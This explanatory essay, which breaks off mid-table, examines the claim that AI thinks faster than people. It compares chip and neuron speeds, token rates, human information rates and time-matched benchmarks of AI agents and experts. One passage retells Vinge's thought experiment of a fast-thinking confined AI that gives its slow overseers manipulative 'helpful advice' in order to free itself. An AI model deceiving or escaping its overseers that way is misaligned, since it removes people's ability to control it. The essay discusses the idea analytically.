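# AI speed and human response: the claim that AI thinks faster, and the case for timelines of months

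## What the claim says and what it combines

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) thinks faster than people is usually part of a longer argument about time. The common version is that AI systems already think much faster than humans, that they improve every few months, and that governments take years to act, so a dangerous or transformative event may be only months away.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), warned of billions of AI agents thinking much faster than people, with danger possible as early as 2027. In the Daily Maverick, the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman made a more careful version of the claim. He gives a timeline of five to ten years, perhaps less, for AI to do a large share of the world's paid thinking and to drive the development of its own successors, and he worries that research capacity and credible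 ways of evaluating AI also take years to build. On the pace of government, The Indian Express, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (2026), quoted Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who has worked on AI policy: "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks or months."

A timeline of months is the boldest reading of the claim. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), described a consensus among people who fear an AI catastrophe that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

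### Basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce new text. A model normally produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code and search for information. It can take many steps without a new instruction for each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmark scores measure how many answers were right, not how long they took.

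Serial speed, throughput, wall-clock time and capability are easy to confuse. Suppose one copy of a model writes 100 tokens a second. This is its serial speed, the rate at which it takes steps that each depend on the last. A thousand copies running at once write 100,000 tokens a second, which is their throughput. A chain of reasoning 6,000 tokens long still takes a minute, because the other 999 copies cannot start on later steps before the earlier ones are finished. If the model must then wait ten minutes for a test program to finish, the wall-clock time, or total elapsed time, is eleven minutes. A chip ten times as fast would reduce that only to ten minutes and six seconds. Capability is whether the system can complete the task at all, and how reliably.

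Growth figures in this debate often measure throughput, though listeners may well take them to measure speed of thought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the number of AI "researchers" the industry could run grows about 25-fold a year. The estimate multiplies a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by a 2.5-fold yearly growth in the hardware available to run models. To illustrate the fall in cost, the paper compares GPT-3.5, a model of late 2022 priced at $20 per million tokens, with a better model priced at about $0.04 by early 2025. These changes could all happen without any single copy thinking faster. The paper also notes that companies could use the extra computing to run fewer copies that each reason for longer.

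### Six links in different units

The argument contains at least six claims, and no common unit runs through them.

| Link | Claim | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI computes faster than people | Steps or tokens per second |
| 2 | Faster computing means greater ability | Gain in success on tasks for a given gain in speed |
| 3 | AI's ability is growing quickly | Change per year in test scores, or in the length of task a system can complete |
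| 4 | AI now speeds up its own development | Rate of progress with AI's help, divided by the rate without it |
| 5 | People and institutions respond slowly | Days, months or years from warning to action |
| 6 | A named milestone or danger is months away | A calendar date with a probability |

A system can produce far more tokens per second than a person and still write rubbish. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produced text that was grammatical but mostly meaningless, whereas GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law four years later. Running GPT-2 a thousand times faster would not have made its text any better. Ability can also rise while answers slow down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists, among the sources of recent progress, methods that teach a model to make good use of more computation on each question. Other things equal, the extra computation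 that improves an answer also makes it take longer.

Fast growth in ability also doesn't show that AI is causing the growth. The same paper puts the increase in computation for notable training runs at about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and for most of that period human researchers with growing budgets can account for the increase. Evidence that AI adds to the pace is newer. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of the AI company Anthropic. According to Rosman's summary, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous rate, and METR thought that AI's help in research probably explained most of the change. He adds that the assessment covers one company and a particular set of tasks, and that the attribution to AI is uncertain.

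Even if METR's figure of "twice the previous rate" is exactly right, a steady doubled pace only halves the time to a milestone. One that was ten years away would now be five years away, and one that was a year away would be six months away. Getting from that figure to "months" therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the milestone was already close, or that the rate will keep rising because each system helps to build a better one. The second possibility is called recursive self-improvement. Rosman takes it seriously but says there is no evidence yet of a cycle that sustains itself without people.

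Anyone who gives a date also needs to define the event they are predicting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who exchange forecasts are often talking about different things. He distinguishes a system that fully automates AI research from one that can do every digital task, and a person could reasonably expect the first well before the second.

Institutions would be slow even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in early 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT came out. The European Union adopted the law in 2024 and has since delayed some of its most consequential rules, according to The Indian Express. Slowness becomes dangerous when events move faster than the response to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile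 crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper compares this to a world where technology advances at its historical pace but every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

A government that needs five years to prepare for an event four years away is already late, so there can be a case for haste even if every forecast of a months-long timeline is wrong.

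The forecast in link 6 does not need every claim above it, so its probability can't be found by multiplying the probabilities of all six. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the product would be about 26 per cent, but that is the chance that all six are true. A person who finds talk of fast-thinking machines confused may still expect a major milestone in 2027, purely because abilities are growing and AI is helping them grow. METR's assessment concerned test scores, and its result would mean the same if the models thought at human speed. Serial speed does affect how much research can fit into a month and how long people have to react once something has gone wrong. The claim that AI thinks a thousand times faster is therefore connected to the claim that we have months only through several others.

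### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

The idea that machines might overtake people quickly is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments). Turing does not explain in the quoted passage how this would happen.

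In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

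The premises of that derivation concern ability, not speed, so they leave open whether the explosion takes a weekend or a century. Good doubted that speed alone would be enough. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he put the cortex at about five billion neurons, working in parallel to an extent that no computer of the time approached. He thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel" too, though he allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations than the brain, whose parts are unreliable. In chess, he wrote, the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination. But he added that much of what passes for imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, so a fast routine worker may look imaginative.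 A large part of the disagreement about link 2 is still over whether that holds outside chess.

Speed became central to the argument with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. To show why confining such machines would fail, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Over several such years, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

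Vinge called this fast kind of mind "weak superhumanity", and he did not think it was the important kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours. "Strong superhumanity" would need a mind that is different as well as faster. Vinge also mentioned the reverse case, a human-equivalent mind on underpowered hardware that would be "literally slow". He thought this was far-fetched, but it is a coherent description of ability without speed.

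Both men also gave dates. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument about machines that design machines did not depend on the date. Vinge, who relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open in late 2026. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years.

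The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew finer distinctions in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. It is somewhat unclear whether this last form must also be fast, but *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

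The three forms correspond fairly well to serial speed, throughput and capability. The summary compares them to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, make more cakes or make better ones. It also gives an example of how the first two differ. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

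In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Bostrom says that a computer emulation of a brain, running ten thousand times faster than the original, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right for a thesis that takes four years, since four years divided by ten thousand is about three and a half hours. But it applies only if the thesis requires nothing but thought, because an emulation that needed a culture grown for two months would still have to wait two months.

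Bostrom held that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can already do well, but share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others. On this view, a fast enough mind of ordinary quality could do the research that leads to a better one. This is the best reason for thinking that speed turns into ability, but it depends on how long the process would take, and a mind like that of Vinge's dog might never complete it.

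## Does AI think faster? From chip speed to thinking speed

Bostrom assumed that his brain emulation ran ten thousand times faster than the original brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, derive the same number from the properties of hardware. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superhuman AI would by default end in human extinction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they also expect AI to copy itself almost instantly and work around the clock.

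### The 10,000-times calculation

A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. A neuron signals to other neurons by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit an unusually fast neuron with a hundred of them a second. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. If "billions" is rounded down to one billion, the sum is

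1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

They conclude that even modern hardware could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than people do it.

The billion is roughly the clock rate of a modern chip, the number of ticks per second of the signal that synchronizes its circuits. Using this figure assumes that the chip completes a useful step on every tick and never waits for data.

The 1,000 is the least certain of the three numbers. For a calculation about speed, it should count the steps that must happen one after another. Some critics of the passage took it as a count of transistors and thought it far too low, perhaps by a factor of millions, but many transistors can work during each step. A neuron has on the order of 1,000 incoming connections. A circuit that added up 1,000 inputs one at a time would need about 1,000 steps, but one that added them in pairs, with all the pairs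 at once, would need only ten, because ten doublings make 1,024. So 1,000 steps is more than enough if a neuron does little more than add up its inputs, but it may be too few if a neuron does something much more complex. Nobody knows what a neuron computes in enough detail to settle this.

The ratio would be higher or lower with a firing rate other than a hundred spikes a second. Nautilus puts the highest rate at about 1,000 spikes a second, which would reduce the ratio to 1,000. Most neurons fire much less often. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) gives a typical range of 1 to 100 spikes a second. At the bottom of that range, the ratio would be a million.

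The sum also relies on an assumption it doesn't include, that software for human-quality thinking exists and needs no more steps in a row than the brain does. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what a machine could do if it had such software. Their number doesn't describe current systems, so the speed of those systems can't refute it.

The comparison dates back to at least 2004, when teaching slides for MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* listed a neuron's message as 100,000 times slower than a computer switch. The slides, headed "Power in Numbers", then gave the brain's 10 billion to 1 trillion neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. In that context, the slowness of a single neuron is a reason to look at how many work at once.

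### Why one token took 20 milliseconds

Erdil's essay, published on the forum LessWrong before the book came out, disputes earlier versions of the same argument. He thinks a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how long useful work takes, and he shows why by tracing the delays in Nvidia's A100 chip.

The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most language models run on. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350, and starting each piece of work adds a further delay. Most of what a language model does is multiply matrices (grids of numbers). With these delays included, the A100 takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to multiply even the smallest matrices.

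A very small job also leaves most of the chip idle. For a multiplication to come close to using the chip's full capacity it has to be large, and then it takes at least 100 microseconds or so. A typical large model passes its data through about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each that have to happen in order. Erdil's estimate for one token is therefore

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

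or 50 tokens a second. Each token takes up about 28 million ticks of the clock.

The 50 is a limit on serial speed. Throughput is much higher, because the chip can work on many other people's requests during the same 20 milliseconds.

These figures are for old hardware, the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020. The 100 microseconds also reflects a choice to use the chip efficiently. At the A100's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, or about 1,100 tokens a second. A large model on one A100 would not get near that speed, because its multiplications take longer than the minimum. Still, a good part of the 20 milliseconds comes from keeping an expensive chip busy, and a company that cared more about speed than cost could let the chip sit idle more often.

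One commenter on the essay pointed out that the objection applies to neurons too, since no useful piece of human thinking takes place within a single spike. A fairer comparison is between chains of steps. The fastest connection between two neurons takes about a millisecond to pass on a signal, according to Nautilus. Another commenter took a human reaction time of 300 milliseconds, subtracted the time signals spend travelling along nerves, and estimated that at most 187 such steps fit between seeing something and moving a limb. The brain therefore gets through about one step per millisecond, while Erdil's A100 gets through 200 in 20 milliseconds, which makes the chip about ten times faster per step. The comparison is rough, because no one can say whether a matrix multiplication and a layer of neurons do similar amounts of work, but the ratio is far below 10,000.

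### Counting operations instead of steps

Erdil prefers to compare total computing power rather than speed. He uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. The brain uses 20 watts to do this, while the H100 uses 700. A leading model at the time needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so the brain's capacity would be enough to run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of the day did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

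I don't think that conclusion follows from these numbers alone, though.

The 10^15 figure measures the brain's total throughput, while 50 tokens a second is a serial speed. A brain could have enormous throughput and still be slow at any one line of thought.

The 10^15 figure is also uncertain. A report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy drew on more than 30 experts and four methods to estimate how much computing would match the brain. One of Erdil's commenters argued that even a perfect estimate would be hard to compare with a chip's rating, because the rating counts results a user can access, while the brain's figure is a guess about its internal activity. Simulating every neuron might take 10^15 operations a second, but a program that reached the same decisions in another way might take far fewer.

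Erdil's measure is better suited to questions about AI's total effect. Eight billion people, each doing 10^15 operations a second, together do 8 × 10^24. He would accept that AI cognition had become faster than human cognition "in some important sense" if all the world's AI systems together did orders of magnitude more than that. By his figures, just matching the human total would take about eight billion H100s.

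### Faster chips and physical limits

In 2025, specialised hardware could already produce far more than 50 tokens a second. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern cites a demonstration in which Llama 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, produced 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That is 30 times Erdil's figure, or two-thirds of a millisecond per token.

Gwern regards even this as far from the limit. Engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, or wire one model permanently into a chip's circuits. They could merge several of a model's layers into one, so that fewer steps have to run one after another. Models could also reason in fewer words, or in a programming language designed to be short. In the demonstration, the model finished its task in about 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern would not be surprised if all the improvements together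 brought this down to around 10. No one has built such a system, and some of the gain would come from writing fewer tokens, not from writing them faster. Gwern's main point is that no law of nature limits a machine of human ability to human speed, and it holds even if the 10-millisecond estimate is wrong.

An engineer who works on AI chips went further in reply to Erdil, estimating that a model could run one to two million times faster than a brain if every connection in it had its own multiplying circuit. Today's chips instead reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model. Building a separate circuit for every connection in a model with 175 billion connections would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

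Erdil doubted the million-fold speedup because of the speed of light. A single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second. The engineer assumed that the brain takes about 1,000 steps a second, so this limit is about 300 times the brain's rate, well short of a million. The engineer answered that designers would spread the circuits over thousands of smaller chips, each with its own clock. Erdil replied that signals between those chips would still delay every token. Even the engineer did not expect anyone to build the machine, since the same silicon would earn more in slower systems shared by many users.

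Another defence of the hardware argument starts from heat. A processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly 100,000 times as much as a brain. Chip designers have usually used extra power to run clocks faster, and chips are now close to the physical limits on doing so, while the brain is far from them. If someone found a way to run the brain's computation in silicon, they could speed it up a lot.

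In an online discussion of the 10,000-times passage, this argument persuaded at least one critic to withdraw an objection and call the book's argument "directionally correct". Another participant disagreed and still thought 1,000 operations per spike was much too low. "Directionally correct" seems fair as a description of a claim about what hardware permits. But the argument does not support the figure of 10,000, because heat per cubic centimetre does not measure the number of steps, and designers can also use power to do more things at once.

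### Measured speeds in 2026

The usual measure of a model's speed excludes the delay before the first token. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, defines output speed as the tokens received per second once the model has begun to generate them.

Large models on ordinary services in 2026 were not much faster than Erdil's estimate. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro produced about 78 tokens a second. *AI Model Comparison*, a web page of uncertain reliability, lists 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

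Part of the reason is commercial. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI charges 2.5 times the standard rate for priority service on GPT-5.5, and it considers charging more for faster tokens an increasingly important part of the business. It also warns that priority service and "fast mode" are different products, so a higher price does not measure speed.

At three quarters of a word per token, 50 tokens a second is 37.5 words a second. Normal speech is about 2.5 words a second, so the model produces text 15 times as fast as a person talks. The other rows use the same conversion.

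| System | Tokens a second | Words a second | Multiple of normal speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for an A100 | 50 | 37.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 68 | 51 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 59 | 23 |
| Llama 70B on Cerebras chips | 1,500 | 1,125 | 450 |
| Speed needed for 10,000 times speech | 33,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

The last row would leave 30 microseconds for each token, less than a third of the time Erdil allows for one efficient matrix multiplication. The ratios also depend on which human activity is used for comparison. Someone reading at 300 words a minute takes in five words a second, which would lower the ratio in the first row from 15 to 7.5.

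### Ten bits a second

Speech rate is a convenient measure, but it may not match the speed of human thought. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the best-known attempt to measure the speed of thought, Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) put human cognition at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the measure can be thought of as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second.

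The researchers went through earlier studies and ran no new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. For each activity, they asked how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time, ignoring variations that made no difference to the task.

Their typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is two words, or about ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of information, although a choice among dozens of keys could carry several. The typist's rate is therefore about ten bits a second. This doesn't count how hard the typist hits the keys. Good typists rely on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

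To check whether slow hand movements were the cause, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder identified the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The record for memorising strings of ones and zeros corresponds to about 5 bits a second.

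The figure of 10 bits a second is best read as an order of magnitude, because estimates vary. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the overall range as 5 to 20 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's own table has a wider range, including 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a lower capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second for cognitive control, the process that selects what to attend to. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and based their estimate on the accuracy of the answers.

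Estimates of human information rates also depend on what one counts. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if the units are sounds and about 13 if they are words, according to estimates in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

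Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains the low number in a similar way. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, but carrying it out takes a great deal of control of fingers, grip and balance. The figure of 10 bits a second counts only the choice. Jiang adds that the measurements all come from behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having such a stream is mostly an illusion, which comes from being able to think any one of many things next.

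Using the estimate of 10 bits a second for humans gives ratios close to those in the table. At the typist's five bits a word, 50 tokens a second is about 190 bits a second, or 19 times the human rate, and 1,500 tokens a second is about 5,600 bits, or 560 times. The table's ratios are 15 and 450. The results are similar because both calculations start from how quickly people produce words. Dividing a chip's internal data rate by 10 bits a second would give a far larger ratio, but a meaningless one, because the brain's internal data rate is also far higher than 10 bits a second. Human senses gather about a billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten.

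### Producing text and thinking

A person may think for an hour before saying one sentence, and the figure of 2.5 words a second measures only the speaking. Reasoning models, by contrast, do part of their work by writing a long chain of intermediate text before the answer, and generating those tokens also takes time.

Suppose a model running at 50 tokens a second writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and then an answer of 150 tokens, or about 112 words. The answer takes three seconds to write, but the person who asked waits just over two minutes. Someone who already knew the answer could say it in about 45 seconds. The model produces text 15 times as fast as that person speaks but still finishes later. At 1,500 tokens a second, it would finish in about four seconds.

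The time a model takes to finish a task depends as much on how many tokens it generates as on how fast it generates them. A model that needs half as many tokens can generate them at half the speed and finish in the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any system in its index of coding agents.

Tokens also differ in value. One of Erdil's commenters calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of computer code an hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes. The same commenter admitted that models of the time could produce little except routine code, so the volume was weak evidence of fast thinking. Erdil pointed out that a pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than GPT-4, so the reasoning that GPT-4 thinks faster than people would also imply that the calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He also noted that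 better models have tended to take longer over each token.

Several people in the discussion preferred to compare speed only on tasks that both a person and a machine can complete, timing each from start to finish. For a task that the machine can't do at all, such as autonomous research in 2024, there is no finishing time to compare. One commenter estimated that, by this measure, the language models of 2024 worked at 10 to 100 times human speed. Erdil agreed that AI can think faster than people, but he disputed the factor of ten million that comes from dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate.

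## What faster thinking adds to ability, and what it does not

Extra speed helps a system only with tasks it already has some way of doing. Running faster would not let a pocket calculator draft a letter, or GPT-2 answer hard questions about science.

In a July note on how to compare AI agents, METR (2026) defines one measure as the least an agent must spend to reach a given score. That amount is finite only if the agent can reach the score, and some agents' scores level off however much they spend.

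Designers can also make a model faster by accepting worse output. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil noted that a model with fewer layers produces tokens sooner, but the tokens are worse. In the extreme case, where quality doesn't matter at all, a program can generate random tokens very quickly.

Speed can also add to ability. A fast model can do more reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best, and many copies can share the work.

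### Spending speed on better answers

Longer reasoning often helps. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) ran two models at low, medium and high reasoning effort on *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, and the results improved with effort.

The gain can be larger when an agent uses the time to test its work. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had the open model Kimi K3 write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Its score rose from 0.184 with 45 minutes to 0.541 with 180. Kimi K3 could not judge a draft's difficulty by reasoning alone, so it had to run the other model on the draft and adjust. Speeding up only Kimi K3 would not have had the same effect, because the test runs take time too.

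Some agents soon stop making much progress. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tracked fifteen agents through one-hour attempts at scientific tasks. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6 per cent of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9 per cent. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1 per cent to Astra's 63.1 per cent. Astra gained only two percentage points in the last 40 minutes, so a faster Astra with the same deadline would probably have solved few additional tasks.

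*Into the Unknown* (2026) found no evidence that agents did better work on open research problems when they ran for longer. Its data are observational, and the slowest agents were also among the weakest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes one agent that ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then never revised its approach again in the remaining 110.

Repeated attempts have simple arithmetic behind them. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

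1 − (1 − q)^n.

A model that becomes ten times as fast can make ten attempts in the time it used to take to make one. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts raise the chance to 65 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, ten attempts raise it only to about 1 per cent, and if each has no chance, extra attempts don't help.

The formula needs a checker that can recognise a correct answer. A computer program with good tests has one, but a business strategy usually doesn't. The attempts must also differ, since ten copies that share a misunderstanding will all make the same mistake. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern suggests running ten fast models in parallel, and using another to pick the best answer, as a substitute for one larger, smarter, slower model. He adds that the benefit is lost if the attempts are redundant, and proposes training the models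 to produce more varied answers.

Copies can also divide a job, which works well if the parts don't depend on one another. But research often proceeds in rounds, where the result of one experiment determines the next, so ten experiments chosen one after another may teach more than a hundred chosen in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, points out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster of computers allows only more experiments in each round.

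Tom Cunningham of METR thinks the returns fall off more steeply for AI agents than for people. In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), he writes that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than humans or not do it at all. Few tasks are possible for an agent only at great expense. If that is right, making agents faster or cheaper adds fewer new abilities than one might expect.

METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which money buys more progress from people than from AI. The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder noted that the paper did not cover the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the horizon may already have moved.

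### Chess in 1997

In 1997 Deep Blue played chess about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. The best programs on ordinary hardware reached only 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, which was the level of a strong master and well below Kasparov. Erdil argues that those programs would have played better than Deep Blue given enough time for each move. In his view, they could already play superhuman chess, but only at a slower pace than humans play.

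The trade worked because a chess program can use extra time to look further ahead. But each additional move ahead takes longer than the last. Suppose that every position has 30 legal moves and a program examines them all. Looking one move deeper then takes 30 times as long, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Real programs skip many of the moves, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

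One participant in the discussion objected that extra time had historically helped human chess players more than programs. People examined few moves but chose them well, so they could follow the important lines much deeper than a program. Programs had their best chances in fast games, where people had no time to plan. People kept their advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where a player may take days over a move. A home computer of the period might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and extra time helps little once the memory is full.

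These positions are compatible because Erdil compared a program given unlimited time with a person given the usual amount, while the objector gave both sides more time. The objection does show that a lead at short time limits may not last at long ones. The memory problem also remains, so Erdil's claim about the hardware of 1997 is less secure than his general point.

Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play chess even in principle. Until someone worked out how to search a tree of possible moves, no one could have proved him wrong with a faster machine.

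Erdil also concedes to people who worry about speed that machines may go quickly from being much slower than people at a task to being much faster, because the computation a program needs to match the best humans tends to fall steeply. A system that needs a supercomputer and a week to do a piece of work may not stay slow for long.

### People and AI with the same time budget

Researchers can test whether AI agents' lead over people fades with time by giving both equal time budgets. RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) was an early test of this kind for AI research. Agents did the whole job, so their scores reflected both how well they chose experiments and how well they wrote code.

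Jaffe and Sherburn separated the two. In TasteVal, the person or model under test describes experiments in words, and the same AI coding agent carries them out for everyone. Each participant has 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of wall-clock time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

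The main result is the chip time an expert needs to reach a score, divided by the chip time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the ratio is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with less chip time because it chose its experiments well. Fast token generation doesn't directly explain the 2.3 figure, because the chip budget excludes the model's own thinking and everyone's experiments ran on the same hardware.

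The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found only components that already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human submissions.

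Unlike much real research, TasteVal's tasks give quick, clear feedback. In a variant on four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from two models, and the ratio for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance with so few tasks, and the experts never had to work without the scores.

### Counting the time a person spends checking

Many comparisons count only the time until the AI finishes. *Buildrix* (2026), for example, compared AI agents with engineers on eight building-engineering tasks. The agents averaged 78 points to the engineers' 84, and an agent's run took 9.3 minutes on average. That doesn't include the time someone would normally need to check a heating model before relying on it.

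GDPval estimated how long it takes to check a model's work. Professionals reported spending an average of 404 minutes on each of its 220 public tasks, and other professionals reviewed those figures. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times as fast. But experts needed an average of 109 minutes to judge a model's output, and they preferred GPT-5's work to the human version only 39 per cent of the time.

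Patwardhan and colleagues then imagined a professional who tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. With M for the model's time, R for review, H for the human's time and w for the model's win rate, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes.

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speedup of 1.12. If the professional keeps asking the model until it succeeds, the expected time approaches (M + R)/w, about 291 minutes, and the speedup becomes 1.39.

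| Model | Win rate | Model's time only | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
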